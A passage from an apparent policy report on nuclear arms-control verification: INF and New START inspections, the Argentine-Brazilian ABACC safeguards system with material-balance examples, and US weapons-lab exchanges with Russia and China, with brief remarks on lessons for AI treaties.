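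Kydd applies his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev's policy. On this reading, a Soviet government that planned to exploit the West would not have given up its advantage in missiles or let American officers into its bases, so when Gorbachev did both, Americans had good reason to think better of his intentions. For example, an American official might start with trust of 0.3, meaning a 0.3 probability that the Soviet government is well-meaning. The official thinks a well-meaning government would accept such terms with a probability of 0.6, and a hostile one with a probability of 0.1. After Moscow accepts them, the official's trust should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72.

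Other scholars explain the same concessions by economic weakness. The Soviet economy was stagnating and the arms race was a heavy burden, so a hostile government might also have wanted to end it. If the official thinks a hostile but nearly bankrupt government would accept the terms with probability 0.5, trust rises only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.35), or 0.34. The two groups of scholars can therefore agree about what Gorbachev did but disagree about how likely a hostile leader would have been to do the same.

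The unequal numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a hostile Soviet leader might have gladly traded many SS-20s for the removal of the Pershing IIs. Pershing IIs in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, whereas SS-20s could not reach most of the United States.

The inspections are harder to explain by economics. Scrapping missiles that the state had already paid for saved little money, and letting Americans into 130 sites saved none. A government desperate for a deal might still have accepted inspections because Washington insisted on them. Economic trouble may also have been why Gorbachev wanted to end the rivalry, in which case both explanations are partly right. An American official cares whether Moscow will return cooperation, and a leader may do so because his country is exhausted. But trust based on that exhaustion is likely to last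 only as long as the exhaustion or the leader does.

American opinion of the Soviet Union changed. In 1983 Reagan had called it an evil empire, but in Moscow at the end of May 1988 he told reporters that he had been talking about another time. The first American inspectors arrived a month later, so their reports could not have changed his mind. Gorbachev's agreement to let them in may have contributed, along with his reforms at home and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, which had just begun.

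The inspections themselves added confidence in compliance and led to some friendships. The Moscow Times (2012) quotes one participant as saying that a generation of officers and defence workers on both sides had "grown up together". Connell, though professionally sceptical, remembered General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspectorate, as a true gentleman.

### The 9M729 missile

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, ten years after the last of the banned missiles were eliminated, but the ban had no end date. In June 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Soon afterwards, according to a commentary from Russia Matters, Russian leaders began to hint that they might leave the INF Treaty.

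From 2014 the State Department reported every year that Russia had broken the INF treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too, mainly over American missile-defence launchers in Romania. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had done it. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Coats said Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Neither test broke the rules by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

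*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that watching flight tests could have been enough to verify compliance with the INF Treaty, since a country would have to test a banned missile at banned ranges. If Coats was right, the Americans detected the violation this way, but only by combining evidence from two sets of tests, and they could not publish all their evidence without revealing how they had collected it.

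Inspectors might not have settled the matter either. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés a canister for the 9M729 and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The Americans stayed away, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range from its canister. For the SS-25, the two governments had agreed on a benchmark, and Moscow had let the Americans check it. They had none for the 9M729, and by then neither seems to have wanted the treaty enough to work one out. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

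### New START

In May 1991, at a ceremony in Texas for the destruction of the last Pershings, Medvedev predicted that the next treaty would build on the INF Treaty's precedents, saying, "The tracks are already made." The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in July 1991 and covered the long-range weapons that the INF Treaty had not. Its main successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

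New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their shape. If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with the same kind of neutron detector that inspectors had earlier used to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. Detecting no neutrons would support the hosts' claim. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the original detector, later built a lighter version, and that the Russians examined it for 30 days before approving it. New START dropped the permanent monitors at factory gates, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

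The two sides also notified each other whenever they moved, converted or retired a missile. By early 2023, the United States had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications between the two sides. If inspectors choose a base at short notice and what they find matches the notifications, they have some reason to believe the notifications about other bases too.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States later stopped sending its own data. Satellites could still count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile. For three years, neither side could properly check whether the other was keeping to the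 limit of 1,550 warheads.

New START expired in February 2026. Messmer (2026) notes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that this left the United States and Russia without agreed limits on strategic weapons for the first time in over fifty years. Both countries had known the expiry date for years but had not begun to negotiate a successor.

The treaties' inspectors had succeeded in showing each government that the other was destroying its missiles, and they kept working through the collapse of the Soviet Union. But they needed the host's permission, and a government that wants to punish its rival can withdraw that permission faster and more cheaply than it can build missiles. The treaties also didn't bind China, whose arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025 by Messmer's estimate. Washington objected that China was free to build as it pleased,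 and inspections between the United States and Russia could not resolve that objection, however well they were done.

### Proposals since

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits after it expired. Messmer, writing in May 2026, reported no American response. She thinks Putin mainly wanted to save money for the war in Ukraine, and points out that his offer left out inspections, data exchanges and Russia's newest types of weapon. It would have required little sacrifice from him, so by the standard applied to Gorbachev it is weak evidence of his intentions. Still, such an offer can be worth accepting if it slows an arms race, and Messmer favoured a one-year moratorium as a start.

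Governments disagree about who should join a larger agreement. The first Trump administration wanted China included, and Russian officials want Britain and France. Messmer therefore recommends smaller steps, such as regular talks between experts and wider use of agreements to announce missile tests, like the one between China and Russia. The specialists she surveyed thought a moratorium would also need confidence-building measures, and doubted that the two governments would manage them. Only ten of the more than thirty people she approached replied, all from Europe and North America, so the survey is limited evidence of expert opinion.

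Physicists have also been working on how to verify warheads, which the INF Treaty let each side keep. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to confirm that a warhead on its way to be dismantled is genuine. A beam of neutrons is sent through the object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, so the energies of the neutrons that get through indicate what the object contains. Earlier versions of the method recorded the whole spectrum, which could expose the warhead's design. The new one uses simple analogue circuits that count neutrons only within a few chosen energy bands. It is a proof of concept for a treaty that would require its parties to dismantle warheads.

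## Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors began visiting each other's nuclear plants in 1992 and still do, whereas American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's missile bases in 2020. Much of the trust between Argentina and Brazil came before the inspections.

### Two programmes outside full safeguards

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry* (Stuenkel, 2015) treats this rivalry as the main fact of South American politics in the period. The military governed both countries for most of the 1970s. Both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 because they thought it unfair. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all others.

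Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna applies them. In Argentina and Brazil, it could inspect only the plants and material that foreign suppliers had sold on condition of inspection, not what the two countries built themselves.

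In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either process can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Brazil's armed forces, dissatisfied with what foreigners would sell them, soon started their own secret programme. Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia and worked on reprocessing at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

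A US intelligence estimate of September 1982, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), warned that if Argentina or Brazil built a nuclear device, the other might move as fast as it could towards a weapon. Later research suggests the danger was smaller. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that some Brazilian officers wanted an eventual weapons programme but never prevailed. The navy won control of the nuclear programme, and it argued for submarine reactors and against bombs. Former officials may remember their own past too favourably, and somebody in the Brazilian air force had a deep shaft dug at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that would have suited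 a nuclear test. Still, neither country seems to have been close to a weapon.

### From river dams to joint inspections

In the 1970s the two governments quarrelled mainly over water. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, upstream of Argentina, which feared the project would interfere with a dam it planned at Corpus. In October 1979 the three countries agreed on water levels. Seven months later Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, went to Buenos Aires and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Nuclear experts had already begun to work together during the dispute, according to *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige*. It quotes Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's nuclear energy commission, as saying that diplomats looked for agreements in fields such as nuclear energy when Itaipu became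 an obstacle.

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. Its last military president had told Brazil's president, Figueiredo, beforehand. Raúl Alfonsín, a civilian, became Argentina's president that December, and José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades in March 1985. On 30 November 1985 the two presidents met at the border town of Foz do Iguaçu, declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful, and set up a joint working group.

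The Brazilian press revealed the Cachimbo shaft the next year. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* counts this as the third crisis the two countries had to get through, after Itaipu and Argentina's enrichment announcement. Alfonsín did not break off the talks, and in July 1987 he took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. That September, after telling Alfonsín, Sarney announced that Brazil could also enrich uranium. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney visited the Ezeiza laboratory that November.

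The visits were better evidence of each government's intentions than of its compliance. A president on a tour cannot tell whether any uranium is missing, but a government that planned to build a bomb would have had good reason to keep its rival's president and his technical advisers out of the plant where it would make the material. The Wilson Center presents the case as support for political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's idea that leaders come to trust each other by meeting face to face. Friendship between the two presidents cannot explain everything, though, because their successors went further after Alfonsín left office in 1989 and Sarney in 1990.

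In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, shovelled lime into the Cachimbo shaft to mark its closure. That November he and Argentina's Carlos Menem created a shared system of nuclear material accounting and reciprocal inspections (Nuclear Engineering International). A treaty signed at Guadalajara in Mexico on 18 July 1991 set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. The treaty also banned nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, which both countries had long defended their right to conduct. Both congresses approved the treaty within five months. ABACC's secretary, Marzo (2025), takes this as a sign of strong political support. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil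 in 1998.

### How ABACC works

Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a governing commission of four, two from each country, and a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians. The two top officials swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. At the end of 2024 there were 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors. Most have other jobs in their countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for specific missions.

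In 2024 Argentina and Brazil carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. Argentina has 50 of the 75 facilities, but Brazil took up 387 of the 543 inspector-days, largely because inspectors had to be present almost continuously while a power station at Angra moved used fuel into dry storage. In 2025 inspections rose to 119, according to ABACC.

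Inspectors who work in the nuclear industry know how a plant runs and are hard to fool, but they might go easy on colleagues across the border. Two friendly governments could also agree to overlook each other's cheating. The IAEA helps guard against this. Under the IAEA's *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), ABACC keeps central accounts for both countries and reports changes to the IAEA every month. IAEA inspectors take their own measurements, and the two agencies must reach independent conclusions. Both agencies sample the same randomly chosen items, so neither can blame a disagreement on having sampled different ones.

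### A material balance

The accounts work much like a shop's stocktaking. Each plant has one or more "material balance areas", where operators measure everything that enters or leaves. The book inventory is the last physical count plus receipts minus shipments, adjusted for material that a reactor creates or uses up. The "material unaccounted for" is the book inventory minus the new physical count.

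Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from uranium with 4 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, this is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in 1,875 kilograms of the plant's uranium. The table compares a year in which nobody takes any uranium with one in which somebody takes 1,875 kilograms.

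| Kilograms of uranium | Honest year | Year with a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Receipts | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Shipments | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Book inventory | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Closing count | 11,990 | 10,115 |
| Material unaccounted for | 10 | 1,885 |

Because measurements are imperfect, the balance is rarely exactly zero even when no material is missing. If the typical error is 60 kilograms, a gap of 10 kilograms is well within it, while a gap of 1,885 is more than thirty times as large. Someone could take 50 kilograms a year, and in any single year the loss would look like ordinary error. But collecting a significant quantity this way would take more than 37 years, and the annual gaps would keep pointing in the same direction. After ten years, 500 kilograms would be missing, against a random error of about 190.

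A significant quantity of plutonium is only 8 kilograms. A reprocessing plant that handled 800 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could lose that much, enough for a bomb, within its measurement error. Neither Argentina nor Brazil runs such a plant, which makes ABACC's task easier.

A cheating plant could also falsify its books by recording only 28,125 of the 30,000 kilograms it had received. Its books would balance, but ABACC compares them with the supplier's records, which would still show 30,000. If the plant put dummy drums on the shelf, inspectors would have to take measurements to detect them. In 2024 they made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, took 49 samples for laboratory analysis and relied on 1,265 seals to show whether anyone had opened a container between visits.

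This kind of accounting needs a substance that inspectors can weigh, so proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to replace it with something else. The accounting also works only for material recorded in the accounts, which would still balance if a secret plant used undeclared uranium.

### What came before the inspections

By the time ABACC carried out its first inspections in 1992, the two countries had settled the dispute over the dams, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, returned to civilian government and shown each other their most sensitive plants. The inspections cannot have caused any of these events, or led Brazil to represent Argentina's interests in London during the Falklands war of 1982.

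The return of civilian government helps to explain the visits, though not the start of the rapprochement, since generals made the agreements of 1979 and 1980. Alfonsín and Sarney both had to establish control over armed forces that had recently governed, and a promise to a neighbour gave each president another reason to ask what his officers were doing in their laboratories.

Both countries fell into a debt crisis in 1982, and expensive nuclear projects became hard to justify. But as with Gorbachev's concessions, a shortage of money explains the cutbacks better than it explains why each country let the other inspect its nuclear plants.

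American restrictions on nuclear exports in the late 1970s gave Argentina and Brazil a common grievance. In 1990 West Germany, a major supplier to both, announced that it would require full safeguards as a condition of new nuclear exports. This probably did more to bring in the IAEA than to bring the two countries together, since they had already been cooperating for a decade.

The experts made contact early, but they stayed in contact because presidents approved. The 1979 settlement looks like the most important single step, because it left neither government with a serious quarrel that it might have wanted a bomb to win. Each state's loss from wrongly trusting the other (*L* in the first section) was already fairly small when the inspectors arrived.

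ABACC can take some credit for the two countries' continued nuclear cooperation. Javier Milei, Argentina's president since December 2023, has called Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, communist and corrupt. The inspections still went on as planned, and in August 2025 the two governments jointly asked for ABACC to have observer status at the UN General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear* (2025). That September Brazil's energy minister spoke publicly of a long-term need for nuclear capabilities for military purposes. The defence news site Zona Militar reports that his ministry issued a correction within days, saying Brazil's constitution allows only peaceful uses. Argentina did not have to rely on the correction, because its own inspectors were visiting Brazil's enrichment plants.

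### The screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It had put screens around the plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. When IAEA inspectors asked to see the machines, Brazil refused, saying it had to protect its technology from competitors. Some foreign critics suspected it of hiding parts copied from a European design. The IAEA was also in a dispute with Iran, and would have found it hard to refuse Iran a concession it had made to Brazil. Late that year Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise that let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves but kept the centrifuges covered.

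The four-party agreement already allowed a country to ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without seeing what happens inside. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, enters this area. If the plant makes fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235 and leaves waste with 0.3 per cent, about 111 kilograms of product and 889 of waste should come out, containing 4.4 and 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235. If only 80 kilograms of product comes out, inspectors can tell that 31 kilograms is missing without seeing the centrifuges.

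The balance would miss undeclared uranium that someone secretly brought in and took out again. Someone might also rearrange the pipes to enrich the uranium much further, which is one reason the IAEA wanted to see the pipes. Inspectors also collect dust, because a few particles can reveal the level of enrichment. ABACC took 56 such samples in 2024.

Argentina's inspectors faced the same screens, but Argentina does not seem to have joined the complaint. Other governments did not come to share its trust in Brazil. They have continued to press both countries to sign an additional protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access, including to undeclared sites, but neither has signed one. In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Shimizu (2025) called the protocol part of the current standard of verification.

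### The submarine

Brazil's navy is still working on its nuclear-powered submarine, which will carry conventional weapons. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that it is now due thirteen years late. Argentina and Brazil insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion when they negotiated the 1991 agreements, and Article 13 of the four-party agreement provides for it. While nuclear material powers a submarine, "special procedures" replace the normal ones. The country must tell the IAEA the total amount and composition of the material, but does not have to reveal classified information about how the navy uses it.

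The accounts cannot show what happens to submarine fuel after it leaves the plant. The agreement treats this fuel as an ordinary shipment out of a balance area. If the fuel plant in the table sent 500 kilograms to the navy, its book inventory and its physical count would both fall by 500 kilograms, and the material unaccounted for would still be 10 kilograms. Inspectors could not count the fuel while it was at sea, perhaps for years.

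Brazil opened talks on the special procedures in December 2021 and made a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that the agency offered a plan in late 2022 designed to protect the navy's secrets, that inspectors have been visiting the prototype reactor Brazil is building on land, and that in September 2024 they tested a procedure for checking its design without seeing sensitive details. Shimizu said in November 2025 that the talks had accelerated. Any arrangement will go to the IAEA's board. *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, supports that step. Australia has a stake in the outcome because it is buying nuclear submarines from the United States and Britain and needs a similar arrangement. InDepthNews expects the two cases to set precedents for others, possibly including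 Japan and South Korea.

### Why other rivals have not copied it

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under a promise not to attack them, but they do not inspect each other's sites. ABACC's accounts can show that no nuclear material has gone into bombs, but this kind of check is of little use to India and Pakistan because both already have nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also learn things about each side's arsenal that the other could use in a war.

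Most other states accepted IAEA safeguards when they joined the NPT, so a second set of inspectors would add little besides cost. Argentina and Brazil gained more from having their own agency because it let them prove their good faith without first joining a treaty they had denounced for twenty years.

North and South Korea tried something similar. In January 1992 they signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing, and they set up a joint commission to arrange mutual inspections. South Korea wanted inspections at short notice, including at military sites. North Korea refused and demanded access to American bases in the South. The commission met for about a year without arranging any inspections. The two Koreas had never signed a peace treaty, and each still claimed the other's territory.

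## American weapons laboratories working with Russia and China

In the 1990s, scientists who design nuclear weapons for the United States, Russia and China worked together on keeping nuclear material safe, although they had far more to hide than Argentina and Brazil, which had no bombs when they opened their plants to each other. The Americans came mainly from the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories, which design warheads, and from Sandia, which engineers most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts. The work with Russia lasted about twenty years, and the organised programme with China lasted about four.

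### Russia after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its weapons scientists could no longer count on their salaries, and American officials feared that someone would steal or sell nuclear material. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore exchanged visits with the directors of Russia's two warhead laboratories, in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. The laboratories began with joint physics experiments. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that he advised Washington to start the same way with China, because science was always the best place to build trust.

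The two sides then secured stores of plutonium and enriched uranium with detectors, cameras and better locks, and set up accounts that would reveal a loss. By about 2010 the American government had paid for full upgrades at more than 200 buildings in Russia and other former Soviet states. Laboratory staff also helped monitor a separate deal under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. Nobody knows how many thefts this work prevented.

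As the scientists got to know one another, they took on more sensitive projects. American laboratories supported a Russian system for tracking the location and condition of warheads. In 2000 Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an instrument that measured plutonium in detail but kept the measurements behind an "information barrier" and displayed only the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade. Because inspectors would not see the measurements, the instrument could be allowed to measure much more than the neutron detector used under the INF Treaty.

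After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Washington suspended much of the contact between the laboratories. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that they would accept no more help in protecting nuclear material on Russian soil. By then Russia could pay for its own guards and fences, and it had long disliked being treated as a country that needed help. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits both joint work and each country's own efforts with improving security. Those improvements did not depend on continued goodwill, since fences still work after cooperation ends.

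### From Lop Nur to the joint demonstration

Contacts with China's weapons scientists began earlier. In 1978 a Chinese delegation toured the unclassified parts of Los Alamos. It included Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who turned out to have close ties to the weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock to help Los Alamos interpret seismic signals from the site. Five Americans visited in 1990, and Hecker writes that three of them were associated with intelligence analysis, so the United States, like China, evidently hoped to learn something from these visits.

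When Hecker was planning his own trip in 1994, Yang advised him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". The China Academy of Engineering Physics could deal directly with a scientist, but an official had to go through the military. The State Department approved a programme that July but at first limited it to arms control and nonproliferation, and Washington mixed the two roles anyway by having officials from six government bodies supervise it. Hecker complains that this supervision made the laboratories lose the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

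*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is a Sandia project manager's account of the programme. The United States sent no money to China, and each side contributed equipment and work. For the main project, a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, China supplied a vault, real nuclear material and instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. At an earlier workshop on export controls, which 18 scientists travelled 28 hours to attend, one of the hosts said that the Chinese government had to listen to its weapons experts.

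The Chinese also had secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed studying the seismic signals of mine blasts in the United States and China to help monitor the test ban. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might reveal the yields of past tests. Its fear was reasonable, since better knowledge of the local rock had already improved American estimates of Soviet yields.

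### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the arming circuits until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer who has the weapon cannot set it off. John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them at a public conference in Michigan. The administration wanted Moscow to take notice, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans whatever the Soviet leaders intended.

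McNaughton shared the idea but not the design. The strategist Thomas Schelling later remarked that a 12-year-old who had been told the idea could quickly understand the mechanism. During the 1982 visit, Chinese specialists asked Agnew for help with the technology, and he passed the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and helping states without such weapons to get them. But a lock isn't a weapon, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

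A stronger objection was that helping China install the locks could expose secrets about both countries' warheads. Engineers bury newer locks deep in the warhead because a thief can bypass one that is easy to reach. An American who helped install one would need to know how the Chinese warhead worked, and might reveal how American designers had solved the same problem. By one account, Chinese scientists asked again in the early 1990s, this time about older locks, but the United States still did not help. Sharing the older locks would have been much less risky, so fear of the political reaction at home may have mattered as much as secrecy.

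Sharing an idea can take less trust than sharing a design, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose better locks on Chinese weapons would bring the United States a benefit of 9 whatever China's intentions, because they make an accidental war less likely. Helping to build them would also reveal design knowledge, which would do the United States a harm of 30 if China is hostile and none if it is well-meaning. If trust, *t*, is the probability that China is well-meaning, the expected harm is 30(1 − *t*), so helping is worthwhile only if *t* is at least 0.7. Sharing only the idea might reduce the benefit to 4 and the harm to at most 2, which would make sharing worthwhile at any level of trust.

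The potential loss also depends on how much the rival already knows. Before 1996 the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China about 45, against 1,054 by the United States. If the same design knowledge would mean a loss of 30 for the United States in Chinese hands but only 10 in Russian hands, helping Russia requires trust of only 0.1. Hecker similarly argues that the Russians worked with the Americans as peers, while the Chinese would clearly have more to learn.

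Locks on nuclear weapons can also make the weapons easier to use. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. A government with good locks might feel safe mounting its warheads on missiles. The locks would reduce the danger from a rogue officer, but mounting the warheads would shorten the time available to stop a war.

Other safety work is even harder to separate from weapons design, a problem that also arises with AI safety methods. Los Alamos suspected in 1994 that China's warheads were not "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at one point might cause a nuclear blast. To fix this, a designer has to understand how the warhead implodes, which also helps in making a smaller one. Chinese scientists told Hecker that October that they wanted a few more tests to improve safety, and they carried out one during his visit to China without telling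 him. The physicist Hui Zhang, whose 2025 history Hecker cites, reports that it demonstrated principles for the advanced warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile. China did not claim to have demonstrated a safer explosive in a warhead until its last test, in July 1996.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That part of the inquiry held up fairly well, and two companies later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million. In October the committee extended its work to the weapons laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W88, a modern American submarine warhead.

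The committee finished its classified report in January 1999. In the chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, it alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including all the most advanced ones, and that this had helped China build and test modern weapons. It said China's methods included espionage, reading open publications, and "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists.

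A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence that April. It agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up China's weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. It also advised against ending scientific contacts. A group of Stanford scholars criticized the Cox Report more harshly, finding that it got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions.

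Neither review shows that anything leaked through the exchange programme. The informant came forward in 1995, before the programme's workshops began in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been the source of what he brought. Earlier visits could have been, though nobody has shown that they were. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the programme, says that elaborate controls were in place from the start. It was written by people who wanted the exchanges to continue, but Prindle had described the same government oversight before the accusations.

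The public debate centred on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors kept him in solitary confinement for months but never charged him with espionage. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos remain unproven.

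Hecker himself gives a more serious argument against the exchanges than the risk of a stolen blueprint. He thinks Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories did science than in particular facts, and that China then rebuilt its weapons academy on the American model. If he is right, the visits could have helped China's weapons programme even if nobody revealed a secret. Security officers can control what a visitor reads much more easily than what he learns about running a laboratory. Hecker still thinks the exchanges were worthwhile, because they gave the United States a rare view of China's programme and a chance to improve the security of its nuclear material.

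### Why the exchanges did not resume

After the Cox Report, American agencies discouraged contact with China, and Beijing cut its ties with the laboratories. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker in 2004 that he wanted to resume cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the Chinese weapons work, first required a letter from the American government stating that the past cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the government never sent the letter.

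The quarrel over one word was also personal for Hu, who said the Cox Report had hurt him and Qian. Many people in China had believed the report too, and concluded that their celebrated weapons pioneers had merely copied stolen designs. Even friends and relatives doubted some of the pioneers.

Civilian cooperation recovered, as Pregenzer (2011) recounts in *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China*. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve protection at 11 Chinese facilities holding radioactive sources. But China's weapons academy mostly did not take part, and the Americans could not tell how much of the improved security reached its sites. In 2014, Zhang was proposing to resume the exchanges with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*. Meanwhile,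 China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's, so stopping the American programme did not isolate them.

American politicians ended the Chinese programme and kept the Russian one for reasons beyond espionage. The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames in 1994 and Robert Hanssen in 2001 for spying for Moscow, but the laboratories continued to work with Russia. Neither man worked at a weapons laboratory, which made it easier to separate their cases from the laboratories' work. Congress could also see the benefit of working with Russia, where unpaid guards were protecting tonnes of plutonium. Hecker had expected similar turmoil in China's weapons complex but did not find it. The Chinese programme's benefits were smaller and slower to appear, so its supporters had little to show the public when the accusations came.

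The scientists probably did trust one another, but the programmes depended on trust between states, which is a judgement made by the people who can stop the cooperation. In Washington, those people included legislators who had never met a Chinese physicist.

### The science and technology agreement

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed a much broader agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It set the terms for scientific cooperation between the two governments, and China also treated it as support for cooperation between universities. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits work under it with helping to prevent millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine. By 2015 American researchers had more co-authors in China than in any other country, though joint publications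 have fallen since 2018.

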